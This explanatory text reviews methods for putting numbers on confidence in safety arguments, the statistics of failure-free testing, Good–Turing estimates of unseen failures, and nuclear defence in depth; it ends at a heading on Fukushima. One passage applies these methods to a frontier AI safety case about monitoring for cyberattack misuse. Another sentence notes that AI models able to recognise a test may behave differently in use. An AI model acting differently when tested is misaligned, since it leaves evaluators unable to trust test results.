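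The idea has nevertheless spread. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reported in 2015 that the US Food and Drug Administration recommended a separate confidence argument in assurance cases submitted to it. The third version of SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) added claim points to the notation.

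## Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

A manager who reads a confidence argument learns why the engineers trust their safety case, but may still wonder how much confidence those reasons justify overall. With a number, the manager could compare two arguments or decide whether another month of testing is worth the cost. Aviation standards sort aircraft software into five levels by how dangerous a failure would be, and companies can spend less on assuring software at the lower levels. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that numbers could help engineers decide where to economise.

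In this method, confidence is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief that a claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence. Assessors estimate confidence only after the engineers have dealt with every defeater and judged the argument logically sound. They start with the evidence at the bottom of the argument and work up one step at a time to the top claim.

### From a test result to a probability

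For each piece of evidence E, the assessor estimates P(C | E), the probability that claim C is true given that evidence. A high value does not show that the evidence was any good, because the assessor may have been just as confident before seeing it. Good's measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, checks for this:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

This measure is the logarithm of the ratio calculated earlier for the warehouse robot. If the two probabilities are equal, it is zero and the evidence neither supports nor undermines the claim.

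Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented numbers, in which correct software passes its tests 98.5 percent of the time and incorrect software passes 33 percent of the time. The ratio is about 3, so the measure is about 0.5 in base-10 logarithms. After a pass, the software is correct with probability 99.5 percent. The other numbers imply that this probability was already 98.5 percent before the test, so the pass added one percentage point.

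The tests are weak because the method for deciding whether software passes is unreliable. When the engineers first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, incorrect software passes only 13 percent of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

The bottom probability is the hard one to estimate, because it includes a guess, like *q* for the robot, about faults nobody has thought of.

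### Combining several claims

A claim higher up the argument usually depends on several subclaims, and the assessor has to combine their confidence values into one. Bloomfield and Rushby compare ways of doing this for three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. In the table, *c* is the confidence in a subclaim and *d* is the doubt.

| Method | Formula | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
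| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | All three must be true, and they may be related in any way | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | All three must be true, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Chain | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | All three must be true, and later ones depend on earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Each deals with a separate share *w* of the concerns | 0.865 |
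| Maximum | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | All support the same conclusion, and the best one covers everything the others do | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | All support the same conclusion, and their weaknesses are independent | 0.997 |

The chain uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With equal weights, the average is 0.85.

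The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, even though the starting confidence in the three subclaims is the same in every case. A reader checking such a number should therefore first ask how the assessor thought the subclaims were related.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend estimating confidence in an argument by adding up the doubts about its claims or by multiplying together the confidence in each claim. They now reserve both methods for special cases, because each extra claim lowers the result, and a long argument ends up with very little confidence in its top claim however carefully the engineers made it.

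### Two methods that check the same thing

Suppose engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines that should never run but that a fault might trigger. Testing makes them 95 percent confident, and static analysis makes them 90 percent confident.

Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area on a page. Testing removes 95 percent of the area. If static analysis has different weaknesses from testing, it should remove 90 percent of what is left. The remaining doubt is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent.

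The engineers also need a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in this sideclaim. If that confidence is 90 percent, the total falls to 0.995 × 0.90, or about 89.5 percent.

This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, despite the addition of a second good method, because the multiplication counts confidence as zero if the methods are not independent. Testing would still support the claim in that case. If we give it 95 percent there, the total is 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99 percent. The 89.5 percent is better understood as a cautious lower limit.

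The product of doubts can also overstate confidence. Suppose the engineers were already 90 percent confident before any checking and learned nothing from the static analysis. They would still be 90 percent confident after it, so the formula would cut the doubt left by testing to a tenth. Bayes' theorem would leave total confidence at 95 percent. Good's measure would reveal the problem, because it would be zero for the static analysis. This is a good reason to calculate this measure first, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

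### Where the missing hazard goes

When engineers argue safety hazard by hazard, the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby attribute 60 percent of the risk to hazard 1 alone, 30 percent to hazard 2 alone, and 10 percent to other cases, such as both together. Confidence in the three parts is 90, 95 and 80 percent, so the average weighted by risk is 90.5 percent. Multiplying this by the 99 percent confidence in the sideclaim gives an overall confidence of 89.6 percent.

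The sideclaim limits confidence in the whole argument. If the engineers are only 90 percent confident that the list of hazards is complete, their confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed 90 percent, however well they test the hazards on the list. This is an advantage of the method, because good test results cannot hide a poor search for hazards. But somebody still has to judge whether the evidence about the search justifies 90 percent or 99 percent.

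Assessors can also weaken the ceiling by accident. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the third part could stand for "everything else". If unlisted hazards go there, they carry only 10 percent of the weight. Even if the engineers had no confidence in that part, the average would fall only from 90.5 to 82.5 percent. The same doubt in the sideclaim would reduce the total to zero, so it seems safer to keep unlisted hazards there.

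A system with several hazards is safe only if *all* of them are under control, and the weighted average doesn't give the probability of that. If the three parts are 90, 95 and 80 percent likely to be under control, the probability that all of them are cannot exceed 80 percent, but the weighted average is 90.5 percent. The average is a correct probability if the system will face exactly one of the three situations, as when a drone's only flight will be in sun, rain or snow. Otherwise it makes more sense as the share of the risk that the engineers have dealt with, which is still useful to know.

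### The NASA critique

In 2016, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each statement depends on other statements. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of representing uncertain evidence, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' example for each technique, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed believable.

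They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no reproducible worked example, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for this kind of test.

In six techniques, good evidence about one thing could mask missing or contrary evidence about another. For example, a technique by Ayoub and colleagues scores how sufficient the evidence for each claim is, then averages the scores. Graydon and Holloway extended the technique's example to 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the engineers have eliminated the first 20, which score 0.8 each. The last hazard scores 0.815, so the average is 0.801.

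Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, so the proof does not show what it was meant to. The score for that hazard drops to 0.05. The new average is

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

This is only slightly lower, and the technique would still accept the argument, although nobody has shown that the hazard is under control.

Three techniques were also sensitive to how engineers group the hazards. If engineers relabel the nineteen well-supported hazards as one large hazard, three scores remain and their average is lower, at 0.555, even though the system and the evidence are unchanged. Graydon and Holloway report a larger fall, to 0.079, but they seem to have divided by 21 instead of 3.

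Another of their counterexamples is the most relevant to unforeseen failures. A technique by Zhao and colleagues uses a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system is safe. With 85 percent confidence that the hazard list is complete, the result is 89.5 percent. When Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in completeness to 99.9 percent, the result rose to 90.0 percent, and when they lowered it to 0.1 percent, the result was still 86.4 percent. Someone almost certain that the list had gaps would therefore still calculate high confidence in the system's safety, because a table in the network gives the premises at least an 80 percent chance of being adequate even when the list is incomplete.

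Graydon and Holloway also complain about the lack of evidence that any of the techniques work. Most of the inventors offered only an example in which their technique gave a plausible answer. One group ran an experiment with 31 students, but used the same data to tune the technique and to test it. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway would like to see whether different people who use a technique on the same argument get similar numbers, and whether systems with low scores go on to have more accidents.

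### Does the 2025 reply meet the objections?

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the masking objection by saying that their method checks the logic first. Nobody would accept a subclaim with a score of 0.05 as true, so the claims above it would be unsupported and the engineers would have to fix the case before anyone calculated a number.

This deals with the extreme example, but only because of the logical check. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to low confidence in one subclaim among many. Suppose there are twenty equally weighted hazards, each with its own subclaim. The assessors are 99 percent confident in nineteen subclaims and 70 percent confident in the last, which they decide is just enough to accept it as true. The average is nearly 98 percent, and a manager who sees only that figure will miss the doubt about the last hazard.

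Bloomfield and Rushby point out that assessors would at least have a number for each subclaim, so they could notice the weak one and investigate. They also suggest using the older formulas as a warning, and here the product of about 58 percent should make people look again. These precautions greatly weaken the objection to the method as a whole, but it still applies to the final number.

They call the grouping objection contrived. They argue that engineers who split one test campaign into ten smaller ones should have less confidence in each, so the total should not change much. This is right for evidence, but Graydon and Holloway were talking about splitting hazards, and each new hazard may have evidence as good as the original's. A better answer is to choose the weights carefully. For example, two equally weighted hazards with confidence of 95 and 50 percent have an average confidence of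 72.5 percent. If the engineers split the first into ten hazards at 95 percent and weight all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9 percent. If the ten share the original hazard's weight, the average stays at 72.5 percent.

The reply is most convincing on completeness. In Zhao's example, confidence in the listed hazards is 90 percent. Multiplying this by the three levels of confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5, 89.9 and 0.09 percent, so severe doubt about completeness now greatly lowers the result.

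Bloomfield and Rushby do not meet the demand for evidence, because their report contains no experiment showing that assessors agree with each other or that the numbers predict anything. They describe the numbers as a supplement to the logical argument and the search for defeaters, useful mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak spots. That is a reasonable use for an untested method, but it would be unreasonable to base the decision to release a dangerous system on whether the total came to 96 percent or 94.

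### Alternatives to a single probability

Dempster–Shafer theory lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. Someone looking at a distant signal light might assign 0.5 to red, 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "red, yellow or green". Their belief that the light is red is 0.5, but they have no evidence against red, so its plausibility is 1. The gap between belief and plausibility represents what they don't know. But the theory starts from a list of possible colours, so, like other methods, it has trouble with a possibility that nobody listed.

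*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a small programming language that replaces exact numbers with words. "High" confidence, for example, might fully include values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly include values just outside that range. Engineers write their own rules for combining the words, such as "if either piece of evidence is low, the claim is low". Readers can inspect the rule, and this one would prevent masking. However, the language's one built-in rule averages the levels, which could bring masking back. So far, Diemert and Weber have shown the language on a worked example from the car industry.

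Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of rating it on a scale. They call a claim true only if the knowledge behind it is strong. If a sideclaim is uncertain, so is the claim above it, whatever the other evidence. In their example, software that finds cracks in photographs matches human experts who look at the same photographs. But the experts might find more cracks if they inspected the structure in person, and that doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain.

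This method avoids false precision and prevents good evidence elsewhere from hiding the doubt. Applied strictly, though, it would leave almost every hazard argument uncertain, because engineers can rarely rule out a missing hazard. Hafver and colleagues therefore let engineers assume a claim if they can enforce it, or if they can detect when it stops being true and respond. For a hazard list, that would mean noticing an unlisted hazard in service before it did serious damage. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real cases.

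### An AI example

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the two older formulas to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. It also cites a study in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

The claim is that if somebody uses the AI system for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. It depends on three subclaims:

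- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

For each subclaim, Barrett and colleagues made up two numbers, one for how well the evidence supports it and one for its sideclaim, and multiplied them. For monitoring, the numbers were 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 48 percent. The other two subclaims came to 81 and 56 percent.

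The doubts are therefore 52, 19 and 44 percent. They add up to 115 percent, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. The claim may still be true, but these numbers don't guarantee any confidence above zero if the subclaims could be related in any way. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22 percent. The argument also has a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay, and including it at 80 percent reduces the product to about 17 percent.

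Barrett and colleagues worry that the subclaims are not independent, since the same team and budget may be behind all three. Bloomfield and Rushby later reanalysed the example and argued that the product is exactly right. Each step matters only if the previous one has succeeded, and they read the estimates as already taking this into account, which makes the product the same as the chain formula. Their argument works only if the experts were estimating, for example, how likely the developer is to update the safety case on time *given* that monitoring has detected the attack.

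The wrong formula would change the result considerably. A developer who treated the three subclaims as independent support for the same conclusion could multiply the doubts and report about 96 percent confidence. A reviewer could not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic, and would have to notice that updating the safety case does not help if nobody has detected the attack.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95 percent for this fragment, which contains seven estimates, three for evidence and four for sideclaims. If all seven are equal, each has to be about 99.3 percent. A full safety case would contain many more estimates. One of the seven estimates concerns whether monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, including kinds nobody has imagined. The defeater they attach to that subclaim is that earlier novel attacks went undetected for many weeks,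 which would make 99.3 percent very hard to defend.

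## What failure-free testing shows about failures not yet seen

The numbers in a confidence argument come mostly from judgement. Engineers can instead get numbers from testing, by running the system many times under realistic conditions and counting the failures. Such testing can reveal failures that nobody foresaw. If some nurses press a device's keypad in a way the designers never imagined, a large random sample of real use will probably include some of those presses.

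A system that is ready for release has usually passed all its final tests, so there are no failures to count. Engineers then have to work out how much evidence of reliability a run of successes provides.

### How many successes a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the occasions when people use it. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who want to claim that the system fails less often than *p* should ask how easily a worse system could have passed the same tests. If they accept a 5 percent chance of being fooled, they need

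(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. For a 1 percent chance of being fooled, the right-hand side becomes ln 0.01, which is about −4.6, so *n* must be at least about 4.6/*p*. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 successes in a row to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses with 95 percent confidence, and about 4,600 to claim it with 99 percent confidence.

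Here, "95 percent confidence" means that a system with failure probability *p* or higher would pass the tests at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the system is good enough also depends on how good it seemed before the tests, so it need not be 95 percent.

The calculation holds only if the trials are a random sample from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in real use and how often it meets each. The system must also stay unchanged after testing and behave the same way in tests as in use, which AI models that can recognise a test may not do. The testers must also notice every failure.

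Even when all this is true, the amount of testing needed soon becomes very large. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its self-driving car does no worse.

### One failure in a billion hours

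Aviation regulators use a figure of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion for a slightly different target, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

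Testing can still take far too long if engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, using what statisticians call a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take more than 300,000 years.

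In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew to 3.6 times its length from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Laboratory testing would almost never reveal a given one of these faults, but it would appear about once a year if customers ran 5,000 copies continuously.

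Systems that seldom have to act take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs about 16 days of testing for the same target, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years.

Computers have also become much faster since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. But the engineers then have to trust the simulation and the software that decides whether each test passed. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others had read into their work, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

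### What a clean record predicts

Often people mainly want to know how likely a system is to run for the next year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this probability for an observer who knows almost nothing about the system and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible.

A system with failure rate λ survives *s* hours with probability e^(−λs), so high failure rates become less plausible the longer it runs. By Bayes' theorem, *s* failure-free hours weight each rate by e^(−λs). Averaging the chance of surviving a further *t* hours over these weights gives

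s / (s + t)

So after 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. So they ask what an observer must already believe to give a system even odds of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. In their example, the observer put the chance at 46 percent before the test, and the test raised it to 50 percent.

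This example slightly understates what testing can show. Under the same formula, an observer with a different spread of beliefs could start at 25 percent and also end at 50. But before seeing the system run, that observer already gave it a one in four chance of running for over a century without failing.

### Starting from the chance of no faults

This initial belief might come from the care that engineers took during development. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, express it as a probability *c* that the system has no faults of the kind that matter for safety. A system without such faults never has a safety failure. If it does have them, it fails with some unknown probability *p* each time it is used. The chance that it survives *n* uses is therefore

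c + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

Only the second part shrinks as *n* grows. Someone who is 90 percent sure that an aircraft's software has no dangerous faults can be at least 90 percent sure that it will not fail dangerously, however long the aircraft stays in service. No practical amount of testing could justify that confidence on its own.

To do better than 90 percent, engineers need to know something about *p*. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them avoid guessing it. The method, which researchers at City, University of London and their colleagues have developed in a series of papers, makes whatever assumption about the unknown quantities gives the lowest final confidence. An early version appeared in Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, if a system has already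 survived *r* uses, the chance that it survives *m* more is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^(r+m)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^r]

Suppose *c* is 0.9, the system has passed 1,000 trials, and people will use it 10,000 more times. The table shows the result for several values of *p*.

| If faulty, the system fails | Chance that a faulty system passed the 1,000 trials | Chance that it survives the next 10,000 uses | Overall confidence in the next 10,000 uses |
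|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 uses | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 | 37% | Almost 0 | 96.1% |
| Once in 4,000 | 78% | 8% | 92.7% |
| Once in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 99.1% |

A system that fails once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed the trials, while one that fails once in 100,000 uses will probably survive the next 10,000. The worst case is a system that fails about once in 4,000 uses, which is rarely enough to pass the trials but often enough that it will probably fail later. The engineers can therefore claim about 93 percent confidence without knowing *p*.

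The table also shows why a pessimistic assumption about faulty systems can lead to overconfidence. Suppose the engineers assume that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability between 0 and 1, so that on average it fails half the time. Nearly all such systems would fail at least once in 1,000 trials, so 1,000 successes give 99.99 percent confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this mistake.

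### How much the prior confidence matters

Repeating the worst-case calculation for other values of *c* shows how much depends on it.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Worst-case confidence if the future is ten times as long as the past | Worst-case confidence if the future is as long as the past |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

When *c* is 0.9, the 1,000 trials add less than three percentage points to the engineers' existing confidence. Ten times as many trials would add about seven. Testing makes more difference when *c* is 0.5, but ten times as many trials still help less than raising *c* to 0.9. If *c* is zero, the worst case is zero no matter how many trials the system has passed, because the method sets no limit on how often a faulty system may fail.

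Prior confidence also reduces the number of test miles a self-driving car must drive, though not by enough. Bishop and colleagues report that the requirement would fall from 275 million miles to 69 million if the developer were already 90 percent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target.

So engineers need good grounds for *c*. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. The same organisation may have made similar products that turned out to have no faults, or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for the first. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify a *c* of 0.9, but 0.99 would take 98 out of 98.

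The rule assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones had no faults. But some may have had faults and never met the conditions that would make them fail. Strigini and Povyakalo propose a weaker claim, that any faults in the old products must cause failures too rarely to matter much in practice. Even this claim requires good records. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting basic evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

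An overlooked hazard affects *c* too. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, counts a system as faulty if its requirements do not match what people need or its assumptions do not match the world. A system that cannot handle a hazard its engineers forgot is faulty in this sense, even if the software does exactly what they specified. Their confidence *c* that there are no faults therefore has to allow for gaps in the hazard list. If they choose a large *c*, they are already assuming much of what the tests were supposed to show about unforeseen failures.

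When *c* is wrong, the early risk can be much higher than the official figure, as Ord and colleagues showed for calculations that may be flawed. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a new system and adds that safe operation gradually reduces the worst-case risk. If engineers are 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, but it may fail as often as once in 1,000 if they are wrong, the risk on the next use could be about 1 in 100,000. In another of the paper's examples, engineers start out 80 percent confident that a system has no more than one accident per 100,000 missions, and they need about 1,000 accident-free missions before they can put the risk on the next one at 1 in 10,000.

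### After a failure

A single safety failure reduces *c* to zero, since the system has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, because people normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after such a failure. Engineers then find and repair the fault, which creates a new system that needs its own *c*.

A repair can fail to work or introduce a new fault, so counting the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting the count of successes again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the number of trials this requires. Their assessor wants to be about 99 percent sure that a system will survive its next 46 uses.

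If the assessor considers all failure probabilities equally plausible, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. One failure raises the total to 9,229. If the assessor states only a few probabilities consistent with that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the totals rise to 46,861 without a failure and 52,320 with one. Most of the tenfold increase in the failure-free total comes from no longer relying on the exact shape of the assessor's beliefs, which is usually the part with the least evidence.

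### When the trials are unlike real use

All these results assume that trials are independent, but tests often resemble each other. Suppose a warehouse robot passes thousands of tests in the same aisle. If every test is nearly a copy of the first, a faulty robot that passed the first will pass them all.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, more successes can even reduce confidence. A good robot that fails once in a million independent trials is unlikely to produce an extremely long clean record, whereas a bad robot in repetitive tests could easily produce one. An assessor who has little other evidence and makes worst-case assumptions will therefore become more suspicious as the record grows. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022)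 describes conditions in which doubts about independence hardly change the assessment.

The operational profile may also change after testing, for example when a company moves its self-driving cars to another city. The old record is then weaker evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has completed 200 scenarios in its new setting without failing. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises worst-case confidence only from 84 to 90 percent, even though difficult situations are less common in the new setting.

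It can also be hard to tell whether a failure has occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can stop a self-driving car from making a planned move. If the monitor brakes and there is no crash, engineers cannot see whether the car would have crashed otherwise. They have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

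The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should, and a log that records only "failure" does not show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to be cautious can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs. Their analysis assumes that somebody has correctly judged whether each decision was a success or a failure, but even the most detailed log would omit a kind of failure that nobody recognises.

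### Counting what has appeared only once

Engineers can learn more from realistic trials if they sort what they see into kinds. I. J. Good, who also devised Good's measure, published a rule for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

It works because an observation in the record, had it come last, would have been a surprise only if no other was of the same kind. The share of observations whose kind appears exactly once is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the next one will be a surprise.

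The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Engineers can sort the inputs by which parts of the program they reach. Suppose that after a million inputs, five parts have each been reached only once. The chance that the next input reaches somewhere new is then about 5 in a million. If no input has caused a crash yet, a crash would also be something new, so engineers can use the same figure as a rough upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

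This works if the tool always picks inputs the same way. Many fuzzing tools instead generate more inputs like the ones that reached new code. Böhme and his colleagues later found that the usual estimates are far too low for these tools, because each tool gets better at finding new things as it runs.

Carmakers face a similar problem under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. For example, the software may mistake a reflection for an open road even when the camera works perfectly. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to find as many of the unknown hazardous scenarios as they can and argue that the risk from the rest is acceptable.

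Suppose test cars drive a million kilometres on a random sample of ordinary trips. Engineers find 200 cases in which a car dangerously misread the scene, and sort them into 40 kinds. Twelve of the kinds occurred only once. The chance that the next dangerous misreading is of a new kind is therefore about 12/200, or 6 percent. The cars dangerously misread a scene about once every 5,000 kilometres, so they meet a new kind about once every 83,000 kilometres. If 10,000 customers each drive 15,000 kilometres a year, they will have about 1,800 dangerous misreadings a year of kinds that never appeared in testing.

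This is a useful estimate of the risk from failures nobody has described, but it applies only to the car the engineers tested. If they retrain the software to handle the 40 known kinds, the estimate no longer applies, because the retrained software may have new weaknesses.

The rule gives an estimate of zero if every kind has occurred at least twice, which is too optimistic. Engineers can get a safer figure by fixing their list of kinds partway through and treating the remaining observations as a new test. If the next 100 misreadings are all of kinds already on the list, they can use the 3/*n* formula to say with 95 percent confidence that less than 3 percent of misreadings are of other kinds.

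The estimate also depends on how engineers sort their observations. If they put several of the twelve rare kinds into one broad category, the estimate falls, even though the car is no safer. Independent people could each sort the same record to see how much the estimate varies.

A bigger problem for safety is that the rule counts all misreadings equally. A kind that occurs once in 100 million kilometres adds almost nothing to the estimate, but it may be the kind that kills people. Engineers could count only the misreadings that might have killed somebody, but they would have much less data. If there were ten of these and three were of kinds seen only once, the estimate would be 30 percent, but it could easily be far from the true figure.

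## Nuclear power: safety margins, independent layers and diverse evidence

A kind of failure too rare to show up in testing may still be the worst one, and at a nuclear power station it could force a whole region to evacuate. Nuclear regulators accept that engineers will not predict every such failure, so they limit how far anyone may rely on safety analysis and require protections that should still work if the analysis left something out.

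### What the risk calculation leaves out

Nuclear engineers estimate a plant's risk with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and work out which further failures would let the reactor core melt. If a certain pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 1,000, that sequence melts the core about once in a million years. The engineers then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they have identified. The total leaves out any sequence they missed, so it understates the plant's risk.

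The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its main guide to the subject is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017). The guide distinguishes completeness uncertainty from doubts about the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails, and from doubts about how to model something, such as a leaking pump seal.

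When analysts know what a PRA leaves out, they can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the missing risk and ignore it if it is still tiny. For example, a PRA may cover a reactor at full power but not while it is shut down for refuelling. But analysts can't do this for something nobody has recognised. The NRC's 2007 draft of the guide included such unrecognised phenomena in completeness uncertainty. The detailed method in the 2017 revision, which the NRC still listed as the latest in August 2026, covers only known omissions.

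### Margins and layers

The NRC deals with the rest through rules about the plant itself. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (third revision, 2018), is for owners who want to change a licensed plant. Suppose an owner calculates that a backup pump hardly reduces the risk and asks to remove it. The NRC considered a more generous policy that could have allowed this. It chose instead to permit only small increases in risk, and only if the plant keeps enough safety margin and defence in depth. It cited the uncertainties and the new safety issues that keep emerging, even in a mature industry. The owner must also monitor the effects of the change.

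A safety margin is the gap between what a part should have to withstand and what it can withstand. If engineers calculate that an accident could raise the pressure in a building to four atmospheres, they might build it to hold six. The extra strength helps with any cause of high pressure, including one nobody considered. It doesn't help if somebody leaves a valve open and radioactive gas escapes at low pressure. So a margin protects against unforeseen causes only when they act through a quantity the engineers planned for, such as pressure.

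Defence in depth means having several successive protections, so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit the harm. The NRC describes four layers:

- a robust plant that seldom gets into trouble;
- systems that stop trouble from melting the core;
- a containment that holds the radioactive material if the core does melt;
- protection for the public if the material escapes, for example by building in thinly populated areas and planning evacuations.

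The NRC calls defense in depth an effective way to allow for "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms", which by definition are missing from the analysis. It works because the later layers deal with the consequences of a failure. A containment building can hold radioactive gas whether the core melted because of a burst pipe or something nobody had imagined.

The layers also have to fail independently. If each of the four failed one time in 100, and their failures were unrelated, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. But if a single cause had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating all four, they would fail together at least that often, and improving each layer separately would achieve almost nothing. The NRC therefore asks owners to preserve independence and diversity, to keep a reasonable balance between the layers, and to avoid relying too much on routines such as inspections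 to make up for weak equipment. Its rules for licensing new reactors, in the copy published by Lexaris, define defence in depth as at least two independent layers, with no exclusive reliance on any one of them, however robust.

Layers can share an assumption as well as equipment. A pump and its backup may have different manufacturers and separate power supplies, yet both may depend on the same calculation of how high the river can rise.

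### One flood at Fukushima

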